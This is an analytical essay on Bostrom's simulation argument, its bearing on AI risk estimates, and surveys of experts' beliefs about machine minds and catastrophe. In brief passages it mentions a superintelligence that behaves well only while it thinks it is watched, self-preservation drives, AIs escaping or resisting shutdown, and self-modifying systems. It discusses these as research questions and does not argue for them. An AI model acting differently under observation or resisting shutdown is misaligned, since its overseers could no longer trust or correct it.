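Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation (*Are you living in a computer simulation?*, 2003) assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it copied the computations of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse. Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith reject this assumption. Bostrom estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Simulating the brains of 100 billion people for fifty years each would therefore take between about 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's printed total is ten times lower, apparently because of a multiplication error.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, running at 10⁴² operations a second, could perform them all in far less than a thousandth of a second.

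Bostrom calls a run of this kind, covering the whole mental history of humankind, an ancestor simulation. He calls a civilisation posthuman once it has most of the technology that physics allows. His conclusion is that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level die out or stall before becoming posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation wants to run ancestor simulations.
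3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Then for every original history there are f_P f_I N_I simulated ones. If original and simulated histories contain about the same number of people on average, the share of all people who live in simulations is

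f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1).

Suppose that f_I N_I = 100, meaning that posthuman civilisations run an average of a hundred simulations each. If half of all civilisations become posthuman, there are fifty simulated histories for each original, and the simulated share is 50/51, or about 98%. If only one in a hundred becomes posthuman, there is one simulated history for each original, and the share is 50%. Expecting most civilisations to die out before becoming posthuman therefore lowers the estimated share, because those civilisations run no simulations.

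Extinction greatly lowers the share of people who are simulated only if almost all civilisations die out before becoming posthuman. If 95% die out and each survivor runs 100 simulations, the share is still 83%. Bostrom thinks the number of simulations per civilisation, N_I, is enormous. If it is a million, the share is 99.99% even when only one civilisation in a hundred survives. Ordinary pessimists about AI put humanity's chance of survival at one in two or one in ten, and that pessimism gives them hardly any reason to doubt that we live in a simulation.

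Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the share of people who are simulated to a belief about ourselves. If x% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and nothing in our experience indicates which group we belong to, we should be x% confident that we live in one. He compares this to a harmless DNA sequence carried by x% of the population, where you should be x% confident that you carry it until you have a test. The principle doesn't supply the percentage, though. Harris writes in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, an account of a paper by Teruji Thomas, that the argument can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest.

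In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom argues that simulators would not have to simulate a whole universe, which physicists sometimes object is impossible. They would only have to make the world look real to the people in it, filling in microscopic detail when someone looks through a microscope, much as a video game draws the scenery in front of the player. This answers the objection, but it also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute by physics, since the simulators could fake physical measurements too.

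People who accept the simulation argument still disagree about how likely it is that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide belief roughly evenly among his three options. By 2025 he said only that the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability". In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel gives it a probability between 0.1% and 1%, and cites David Chalmers as giving it at least 25% or so.

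### When the simulators are AI systems

Bostrom notes that if we found a hazard so hard to avoid that practically every advanced civilisation succumbs to it, the first of the three options would become more likely and the other two less. Someone convinced that superintelligence always kills its makers might therefore expect not to be living in a simulation.

That inference fails if the AI runs simulations. The f_P in the formula counts civilisations that survive, but the simulated share depends on whether anything is left that can and will run simulations. In the earlier case, one civilisation in a hundred survives and the average is a hundred simulations each. If the AI that replaced its makers runs simulations at the same rate in 49 of the other 99, fifty histories in every hundred lead to simulations. The simulated share then rises from 50% back to 98%, although just as many civilisations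 have died.

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests why a superintelligence might run such simulations. It might want to know what other AI systems exist in the universe, as rivals or trading partners, and since it can't visit them, it could simulate many ways in which they might have come about. *Our Reality*, another forum essay, looks for signs that we are in a simulation like this. It argues that because history has no satisfying plot and nobody censors its horrors, we are more likely to be simulated for data than for entertainment. This may be a reason to favor one kind of simulation over another, but history would also lack a plot if nobody were simulating it.

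Commenters on the LessWrong post doubt that a superintelligence would have a reason to simulate us. One thinks it would have finished science and have nothing to learn from creatures like us, and another sees no reason to spend so much effort on inefficient minds. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, allows that AI systems might or might not run simulations. If large simulations with conscious inhabitants become feasible, he gives about a 15% chance that humans lose control to AI systems that choose not to run them. Whether a high risk estimate counts for or against the simulation hypothesis depends on whether AI systems would want to run simulations, and nobody has evidence about that.

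### Whether simulators would end the world

Believing that we live in a simulation could directly change someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because whoever runs the simulation could shut it down. Greene (2020), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that this danger is greatest when the inhabitants build simulations of their own, because the simulators' computer has to run every simulation nested inside the first. Programmers today deal with a runaway program by killing it and starting again, and Greene thinks simulators might do the same. They could alter the simulated world instead, but that might ruin the research. For example, a historian studying what caused the First World War would want many runs with slightly different starting conditions, and a run in which the simulators stopped computers from working would be useless as evidence about the real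 past.

Greene illustrates the problem with a computer scientist called Margaret, who has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past life. It ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret starts the program herself. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the original and −1 if she isn't, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If q is the probability that she lives in a simulation, given that she runs the program, its expected value is

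(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

Her copies have the same reasons she has, so if she decides to run the program, the original Margaret probably did too. In that case there are millions of copies and one original, q is close to 1, and the expected value is close to −1, so she should leave the program alone. If death were a thousand times as bad as the results are good, she should leave it alone even if q were only slightly above 0.1%.

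This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice brings about, and some of its defenders find no stable answer here. As Margaret becomes more confident that she will run the program, she should also become more confident that running it will kill her, but if she decides against it, the danger seems to go away. Greene thinks running it is irrational on any sensible view.

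Greene infers that if a civilisation like ours would refrain for Margaret's reasons, we have grounds to think we aren't in a simulation. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* develops this into a case for Bostrom's second option. It argues that a civilisation that can't rule out living in a simulation has a selfish reason not to create one. Starting with a small simulation wouldn't make it safe, because the simulated people may create further simulations until one of them overloads the computer on which everything runs. The paper considers climate change a poor comparison because a country that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's, while a civilisation that doesn't create simulations removes a danger to itself even if others create them.

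The argument holds only if almost everyone is prudent. Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, and only one in a thousand of those ignores the danger, but each that does runs a million simulations. There would still be a hundred simulated histories for every original, so 99% of histories would be simulated. An AI system with goals would have the same reason for caution as its makers, since it could no longer pursue those goals after someone switched off its world, but one reckless system in a thousand would be enough to make most histories simulated.

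Looking for evidence that we live in a simulation raises the same worry. In 2012 a group of physicists proposed checking whether high-energy cosmic rays show signs of a grid on which a simulated universe might run. Greene compares this to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded, because a research simulation may lose its value, and be shut down, once its inhabitants know what they are. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a good test if one existed, but doubts that anyone could design one.

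Greene says that most advanced technology carries less risk of a shutdown than simulations do, because even an enormous computer proving theorems needs a limited amount of computation, while simulations within simulations can multiply without end. Saad extends the concern to AI. He suggests that simulators might end any simulation in which a superintelligence appeared, or seemed about to appear, for fear that it could escape. They might do this even if the AI weren't hostile, and making it safer for its own makers might not help. He adds that a superintelligence might equally lower the risk of a shutdown.

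The size of this effect depends on two guesses. If there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation, and a 10% chance that the simulators would stop it when a superintelligence appeared, then building one adds a shutdown risk of two percentage points. That is small compared with an AI risk estimate of 20%. If the chance that we live in a simulation is instead 1%, Schwitzgebel's upper figure, the added risk is a tenth of a percentage point, which is still ten times LeCun's entire estimate of AI risk. Whether to include the added risk in an estimate depends on how AI risk is defined. An AI system would have set off the catastrophe, but few people who answer a survey about AI and extinction are likely to have this scenario in mind.

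Schwitzgebel thinks a simulated world could easily end overnight, because it would depend on powerful beings who may not be kind. A general risk of shutdown, unconnected with AI, would slightly lower the probability that AI destroys us, since the simulation might be shut down first.

Greene denies that the argument is a version of Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance that God exists worth betting on. The harm he describes is finite, so the probabilities matter in the ordinary way. That answers the objection, but the probabilities still depend on assuming that beings about whom we know nothing behave like today's programmers.

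### Stakes and conduct

The simulation hypothesis may have more effect on how much a catastrophe matters than on how likely it is. Many people who work on existential risk think that most of the value at stake lies in the distant future, in a civilisation that might last for billions of years. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) examines whether people alive now have an unusually good chance to influence that future, and doubts that ours is the most influential time. His paper grew out of a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discussed the claim that the case for working on AI safety is much weaker if we live in a simulation.

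One participant accepted part of this argument. If someone is 90% sure that we live in a simulation, the expected value of reducing existential risk falls about tenfold, because only the remaining 10% of cases include a vast future. But the usual utilitarian case holds that reducing this risk is orders of magnitude more valuable than other causes. If preventing extinction had seemed ten thousand times as valuable as the next best cause, it would still seem a thousand times as valuable. The tenfold drop also requires an unusually strong belief that we live in a simulation. At 20% confidence, the value falls by only a fifth.

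Tomasik (2016), in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, gives an argument that lowers the relative value of protecting the distant future even further. Suppose there are a thousand short-lived simulations of our time and one original, and that everyone in our position reasons alike. If we decide to help a neighbour, a thousand and one neighbours benefit, whereas a decision to protect the distant future does some good only in the original, since the simulations will end before then. The simulations therefore multiply the value of short-term help by about a thousand. Saad reaches a similar conclusion from the risk of shutdown alone. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a world can expect to last about a thousand more years, so most of the value in the billions of years after that drops out of the calculation.

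Arguments of this kind shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. A person who accepts Tomasik's reasoning can still put the chance at 50% and decide to spend their money on malaria nets. But someone who says "I'm not very worried about AI" may think a disaster is improbable, or may think less would be lost than other people suppose. A survey that asks how much priority AI risk deserves would not distinguish between these views.

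Bostrom's advice on how to live has hardly changed in two decades. In 2003 he wrote that ordinary empirical study is the best guide to how any simulators have arranged our world, so we should go on making plans for tomorrow. In 2025 he recommended brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. If fire burns and vaccines work in the simulation, a simulated engineer has the same reasons as a real one to check that an AI system does what its makers intended.

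Bostrom makes an exception for superintelligence, because he thinks the possibility of simulation may affect what a superintelligent machine chooses to do and how we ought to create one. A machine that suspected its surroundings were a test might behave well for as long as it thought someone was watching. In that case the machine's belief would affect the risk, but its designers' beliefs about whether they lived in a simulation would not.

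### From thinking about AI to believing in a simulation

Views about AI can also influence belief in the simulation hypothesis. *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* asks the reader to imagine a soul about to wake up as one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. It wakes as one of the first thousand to work on the most important event in history, the creation of superintelligence. In an unsimulated world, the odds against this are a hundred million to one. But if a later AI runs many simulations to study how AI systems come about, it will simulate the people closest to the event most often, so being one of them is much less surprising.

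The argument looks overwhelming when numbers are added. Suppose an AI pioneer starts with a 1% belief in the simulation hypothesis. If one simulated person in ten is an AI pioneer, compared with one in a hundred million in the original world, then being an AI pioneer favours simulation by ten million to one, and the 1% belief rises to more than 99.99%.

A commenter objected that everyone is special in some way. Given that your name is Alex, the probability that your name is Alex is 1, so you learn nothing from it. The post's author replied that Alex stands out only to Alex, while anybody looking at all of history would pick out the people who created superintelligence. The commenter then pointed out that people in many fields believe they are about to influence the most consequential event in history. If so, the relevant evidence is that you *think* you are at the centre of history, and plenty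 of people in an ordinary world think that too. Suppose one in ten people in an ordinary world believe this about themselves, and one in two in a simulation do. The evidence then favours simulation by only five to one, and the 1% rises to about 5%. The audience is also subject to a selection effect, since people who come across arguments about simulation often already read about AI.

The objection weakens the update but doesn't quite remove it. Bostrom says that someone as prominent as Elon Musk might have an extra reason to believe they are in a simulation if simulators are more interested in important people, though he calls this reasoning murky. A commenter on *Is our universe a Newcomb’s paradox simulation?* goes further and agrees that most observers who believe they live at the hinge of history are in short-lived simulations.

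This argument has force only for people who already expect AI to be the most important event in history, because those who see AI as one more industrial technology have no special position to explain. People with high expectations of AI could therefore be more likely than others to believe we live in a simulation, even if that belief has never affected anyone's estimate of AI risk.

Grey and Segerie list Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of AI risk at 99.9%. He also strongly believes that we live in a simulation, possibly one with indifferent operators, according to *When Simulated Worlds Meet Real Concerns*, a listener's account of his interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. If his risk estimate is typical of civilisations at our stage, only one in a thousand survives. If each survivor then runs a hundred simulations, Bostrom's formula implies that about 9% of people with experiences like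 ours are simulated. Yampolskiy can consistently hold both beliefs if each survivor runs millions of simulations, or if the AI systems that replace the other civilisations also run them.

Yampolskiy's two beliefs don't seem to support each other. He argues for his risk estimate, in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* and elsewhere, by claiming that nobody can indefinitely control a system more intelligent than its makers. The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether we live in a simulation. Indifferent operators wouldn't change it, since they would have no particular wish to harm us and wouldn't rescue us. Someone could also believe we live in a simulation and still expect AI to turn out well, as long as future people or their machines go on to run enough simulations. A simpler explanation for his holding both beliefs is that they rest on a third, that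 computers will eventually be able to do anything a brain can do, and vastly more of it.

The listener instead wondered whether people in a simulation should take their fears about AI less seriously, as a chess player might be sorry to lose but know that nobody was hurt. The comparison fails if simulated people can suffer, as Bostrom's argument assumes. The listener said that Yampolskiy himself spoke about the risk with "genuine passion".

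## Whether beliefs about mind and simulation go together with risk estimates

Roman Yampolskiy believes both that we live in a simulation and that AI will almost certainly destroy us, but one person's views can't show whether the two beliefs usually go together. Researchers would have to ask a large and varied group of people about minds, simulation, AI capability and AI risk, then compare each person's answers. Nobody appears to have published an adequate survey of this kind. Existing surveys leave out at least one of these subjects, or cover catastrophe without mentioning AI.

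### Community surveys

The forum LessWrong has surveyed its readers on and off since 2009. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 readers, 139 of whom gave a probability that we live in a simulation. Their median answer was 11%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 38%. Respondents also estimated the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median answer was 70%, which implies a 30% chance of such a catastrophe.

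These figures describe each question separately, so they don't show whether people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously are also more worried about a catastrophe. Anyone calculating that correlation from the individual answers could easily misread its sign, because the survey labels the second question "Global Catastrophic Risk" although a high answer means a low risk. The correlation would also be weak evidence about AI risk in particular, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would count as a catastrophe too.

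The correlation coefficient, r, is the usual measure of whether two answers go together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the answers have no linear relationship. If the true correlation were 0.2, the result from a sample of 139 would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about two times in three.

LessWrong's readers also have a lot in common. About 70% of respondents to the 2022 survey were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual, and 40% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. If belief in simulation and expectation of catastrophe were correlated among these readers, they might have picked up both ideas from the same author.

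*ACX Survey Results 2024* reports a survey by the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose readership overlaps with the forum's. The survey received 5,981 responses, and anyone can download the answers of about 5,500 people. That sample is large enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.04 between beliefs about mind and simulation and estimates of AI risk, if the questionnaire has usable questions on both, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

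More recent polls also don't show whether beliefs about mind and simulation go together with risk estimates. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, June 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on statements about alignment, including that aligning AI to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to digital minds. A person could agree because they trust aligned AI to treat such minds well or because they think programs can't suffer, and their vote wouldn't show which.

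### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put more relevant questions to 111 AI experts, about one in ten of the 1,090 people invited. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Others were PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and members of the AI safety fellowship that funded the work.

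Field used the language model Claude to extract objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then turned the main objections into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A moral patient is a being whose welfare we should care about. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, followed by the average rating in each profession.

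| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
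| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

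The professions hardly differ on whether AI systems will develop self-preservation drives, although Bostrom's case for worry depends on something like them. They differ far more on whether people could switch such a system off. The safety researchers' averages need caution, though, because all nine are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that they come from seven people.

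Field then linked pairs of statements that the same people tended to accept, using only correlations that were at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The links formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who expect AIs to be tools without goals also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that we can always turn the machines off. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expect self-preservation drives to emerge also tend to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

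These links are unlikely to be due to chance. The nine statements and the question about when to build AGI make 45 pairs, and if none were related, fewer than one pair would be expected to reach a correlation of 0.25 by chance. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak, because one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some links are also nearly automatic. For example, anyone who thinks that catastrophic risks are overstated will be less inclined to say that researchers should be concerned about them, whatever led them to either opinion.

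Field's survey is better evidence that these opinions go together than that experts hold two distinct worldviews. The statements would still cluster in a network like Field's if experts were spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed, rather than gathered in two groups.

Field did not ask about simulation. The statement closest to a belief about mind is the one on moral patients, which Field says "correlates minimally with other beliefs", including those about catastrophe. This is the most direct published evidence on whether beliefs about machine minds correlate with worry about AI, and it counts against a strong connection.

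Field's survey can't rule out a modest correlation. With 111 respondents, a true correlation of 0.2 would reach Field's threshold of 0.25 only about three times in ten. The statement that some AIs "may" be moral patients is also a rough measure of beliefs about consciousness. Because it says only "may", a person with serious doubts could accept it, and someone who thinks machines will have experiences might still deny that we should care about them.

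Field describes support for the statement as similar across the professions, but the safety researchers' average is one point higher than the others'. There are only seven safety researchers, so the gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a group that small would add only about 0.1 to the overall correlation between believing that AIs may be moral patients and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated. A belief could therefore be unusually common among people who work on AI safety and still explain very little of the disagreement among AI experts in general.

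### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field instead explains scepticism by saying that many experts don't know the arguments. One of these is Bostrom's point that different final goals can call for the same intermediate steps, usually called "instrumental convergence". Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) By contrast, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

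People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Similarly, among those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

These differences could arise because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried seek them out. Field's recruiting could also have produced them, since a safety fellowship attracts people who are already concerned and then teaches them the vocabulary.

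One part of the study could in principle separate these explanations. Respondents rated the statements twice, and between the two rounds each read a randomly chosen passage. The passage was either Stuart Russell's writing on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took under five minutes. The experiment doesn't support the idea that ignorance causes scepticism, but it was too small and brief to be strong evidence against it.

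### Whether "tools without their own goals" is a belief about mind

People who accept the statement that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives also tend to think that the risks are overstated. This doesn't necessarily link metaphysics to views about risk, because experts can accept the statement for different reasons. One might agree with Searle that nothing without a mind can want anything. Another might expect future AI systems, like current ones, to do what people ask and then stop. A third might think that companies could build machines with drives but will find that obedient ones sell better. Only the first reason is a foundational belief, while the other two are forecasts that the behaviour of future systems could refute.

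Field's results favour reading agreement with the statement about tools as a forecast. Responses to the statement that AIs could be moral patients hardly correlated with responses to any of the others. If respondents who agreed with the statement about tools had meant that machines can't have felt desires, they should also have tended to deny that AIs could be moral patients, because on most views a thing that feels nothing has no welfare to protect. Field also grouped the statement about tools with the technical objections, which include the one about whether existing paradigms can produce AGI.

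Some respondents evidently mixed beliefs about mind with estimates of capability. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that current language models lack the reasoning to create new knowledge, and then that they "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The first point is about capability, but the second could be about experience or behaviour, and the rest of the comment doesn't make clear which.

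### Forecasts of machine experience

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked about machine minds directly in a larger survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024, they questioned 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a representative sample of 825 US adults. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, which includes perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain.

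When asked about specific dates, the median researcher gave a 1% chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, 25% that one would exist by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. Researchers disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers for 2100 running from 30% to 95%. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that no AI system will ever have such experience, but a quarter gave 50% or more. Disagreement this wide about machine minds could be one source of researchers' disagreement about risk.

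In their main paper, Dreksler and colleagues don't report whether people who expect AI systems to have subjective experience are also more worried about AI. They did ask whether such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience, a belief that could connect the two views. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed, and among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed.

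Someone who thinks a conscious machine would be somewhat worse than an unconscious one, and who expects machines to become conscious, has a reason for a higher risk estimate. But they don't have to accept Searle's view that a machine without a mind is no danger in its own right. They can still expect an unconscious machine to be dangerous enough to worry about.

Answers to another question suggest how often beliefs about minds could limit capability estimates. Respondents chose the tasks for which they thought an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled human. A quarter of the researchers chose developing a scientific theory, 20% chose running a political campaign, and 10% chose accumulating vast wealth. Most of the public thought an AI would need experience to be a therapist or a fair judge, but fewer than half of the researchers agreed in either case. Researchers who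 expect AI to stay weak because it lacks a mind must think both that the relevant task requires experience and that machines won't have it, so at most 10% of the researchers could be reasoning this way about accumulating wealth.

Philosophers are also divided. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while only about 3% said so of the systems that existed then. About two-thirds thought that the room in Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment doesn't understand Chinese, so some philosophers who agree with Searle may still be open to conscious machines. The survey had no question about AI catastrophe, so it can't show whether philosophers who agree with Searle worry less about it than those who disagree.

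### How sampling and wording can mislead

People choose whether to answer a survey, and those choices can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose that half of a town's 1,000 people believe in the simulation hypothesis and half are worried about AI, with no connection between the two. Everyone who holds at least one of these views joins a discussion group. Its 750 members then include 500 believers in simulation, half of whom are worried, and 250 non-believers, all of whom are worried. In a survey of the group, believing in the simulation hypothesis would seem to make people less worried about AI.

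Dreksler and colleagues reduced this problem by telling researchers only that the survey was about AI and paying them about $50. Even so, only 6.2% of those who received the invitation are in the final sample. Field's consent form mentioned AI safety, which may have put off people who dismiss the subject or attracted those with strong opinions about it.

The wording of survey questions also matters. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He complained that many of the questions took an existential-risk perspective, and that some presumed machines would eventually be built that outperform people at every task. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader responds to critics in general, saying that people have underestimated the survey's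 methods because of misunderstandings, which may be partly due to how brief the account of the 2022 survey was.

Dietterich's objection matters especially for studies of beliefs about mind. Suppose a researcher is 99% sure that no machine will ever outperform people at everything, because she thinks this would require a mind. If one did, she would put the risk at 20%, so her overall risk estimate is 0.2%. If a question assumes that such machines will exist, she may answer 20%, and her belief about minds will seem to have no effect on her estimate. If she refuses to answer, as Dietterich did, the survey loses the kind of respondent most needed to study that effect.

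The median risk estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, but it was 10% when the question named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, even though this is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to catastrophe. People who already think of AI as an agent may respond to a question about losing control quite differently from those who think of it as a tool. If so, the wording would change how closely this belief appears to be related to risk estimates, whereas adding five points to everyone's answer would not affect any correlation.

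### A survey that would test the claim

A proper test would ask one sample separate questions about mind, simulation, capability and risk. The question about mind could ask how likely it is that a program on an ordinary computer could ever have experiences. Another could ask whether AI systems will pursue outcomes that nobody asked for and resist attempts to stop them, which would keep the behavioural sense of "goal" separate from beliefs about experience. The capability question could use Field's definition of AGI with a date attached. The risk question should name an event and a deadline, and should not presume that AGI arrives. Dreksler and colleagues randomised the order of their question blocks, which would help here too, since answering questions about machine consciousness might affect people's answers about risk.

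The analyst would then fit an equation such as

L = a + b₁M + b₂S + b₃C + e,

where M, S and C are a person's answers on mind, simulation and capability, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. L is the logarithm of the odds that the person gives to catastrophe. On this scale the step from 0.01% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 50%, so differences among very low estimates still count. (An answer of exactly zero has no logarithm, and would need a floor such as one in a million.) The coefficient b₁ shows how much risk estimates differ between people who disagree about minds but give the same answers on simulation and capability.

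The analyst should also fit the equation without C, since beliefs about mind may affect risk estimates only through capability estimates. Suppose this is so, and that capability estimates have a correlation of 0.4 with belief in machine minds and 0.5 with risk estimates. Belief in machine minds and risk estimates will then have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, but b₁ will be zero when C is in the equation. A vague capability question can make b₁ too large, because differences in capability estimates that it misses may show up as an effect of beliefs about mind.

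To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of r at the 5% significance level, a survey needs about

n = (2.8 / artanh r)² + 3

respondents, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.2 this gives 194. That is enough to test whether beliefs about mind and risk go together at all, but perhaps too few to show what those beliefs add to capability. If holding capability fixed halved the correlation to 0.1, the survey would need about 783. At the response rate that Dreksler and colleagues achieved, 194 answers would take about 3,100 delivered invitations and 783 would take about 12,600.

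Beliefs about mind might also raise some people's risk estimates and lower others'. The 46% of researchers who think that a conscious AI would be more dangerous should become more worried if they come to expect one, while some of the 25% who disagree may expect it to be kinder than an unconscious machine. If a survey doesn't measure this difference, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. To avoid this, the survey can include a question about whether consciousness would make a machine more or less dangerous, and the analysis can let b₁ vary with the answer.

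Dreksler and colleagues plan to release their survey data, which would allow an easy first test. Each respondent saw a random half of the statements on governance and danger, so about 260 researchers rated the one on whether conscious AI would be more dangerous. Most researchers also gave a probability that machines will never have experiences, so anyone could check whether the two answers are related. The danger rating would not replace a risk estimate, because a person can think conscious machines are more dangerous than unconscious ones and still consider both fairly safe.

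Even a well-designed survey would not show whether beliefs about mind influence risk estimates or the reverse, since fearing AI may lead people to think it has a mind. An experiment could address this by having a random half of the respondents read the best arguments for and against the Chinese Room, and the other half something unrelated, before asking everyone about minds and risk. It would need far more people per passage than Field had, and probably more than five minutes of reading.

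## Whether faster progress since 2023 changed risk estimates

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do, their risk estimates should have moved closer together since 2023. AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, so people who thought the risk was low because progress would be slow had reason to reconsider. Those who already expected fast progress had little to revise.

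In an invented example, Cara gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2050 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, so her risk estimate is 2%. Dev gives 90% and 30%, so his is 27%. After a few years of rapid progress, Cara raises her chance of arrival to 60% and Dev raises his to 95%. Her risk estimate rises to 12% and his only to 28.5%, so the gap between them falls from 25 percentage points to about 17.

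Suppose instead that Cara had given transformative AI the same 90% chance as Dev, but only a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe if it arrived. Her overall risk estimate would have started at 0.9%, and the same news would have raised it to 0.95%. The gap between her and Dev would have grown slightly. Convergence would therefore support the capability explanation, and a persistent gap would count against it, as long as the news surprised the sceptics and somebody measured comparable estimates before and after.

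### Forecasts that were too low

AI progress surprised the forecasters behind the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 extinction estimates. They were domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records on short-run questions) who forecast many threats to humanity in a tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

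| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had also given lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than the AI experts had. So the less worried group had underestimated AI more, as the capability explanation predicts. But the two groups differ in many ways, and the Institute found no such pattern among individuals. Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

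That result is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the accuracy score covers all 38 questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would do well on the AI questions, badly on hydrogen and about average overall. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a better comparison, though there are few of them. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, so a good score on short-run questions may reflect little insight that would help in forecasting 2100.

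Progress has continued since the check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that those without formal proofs could contain errors. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection and notes that systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can propose and test changes that make them better at changing themselves. It adds that such results don't by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

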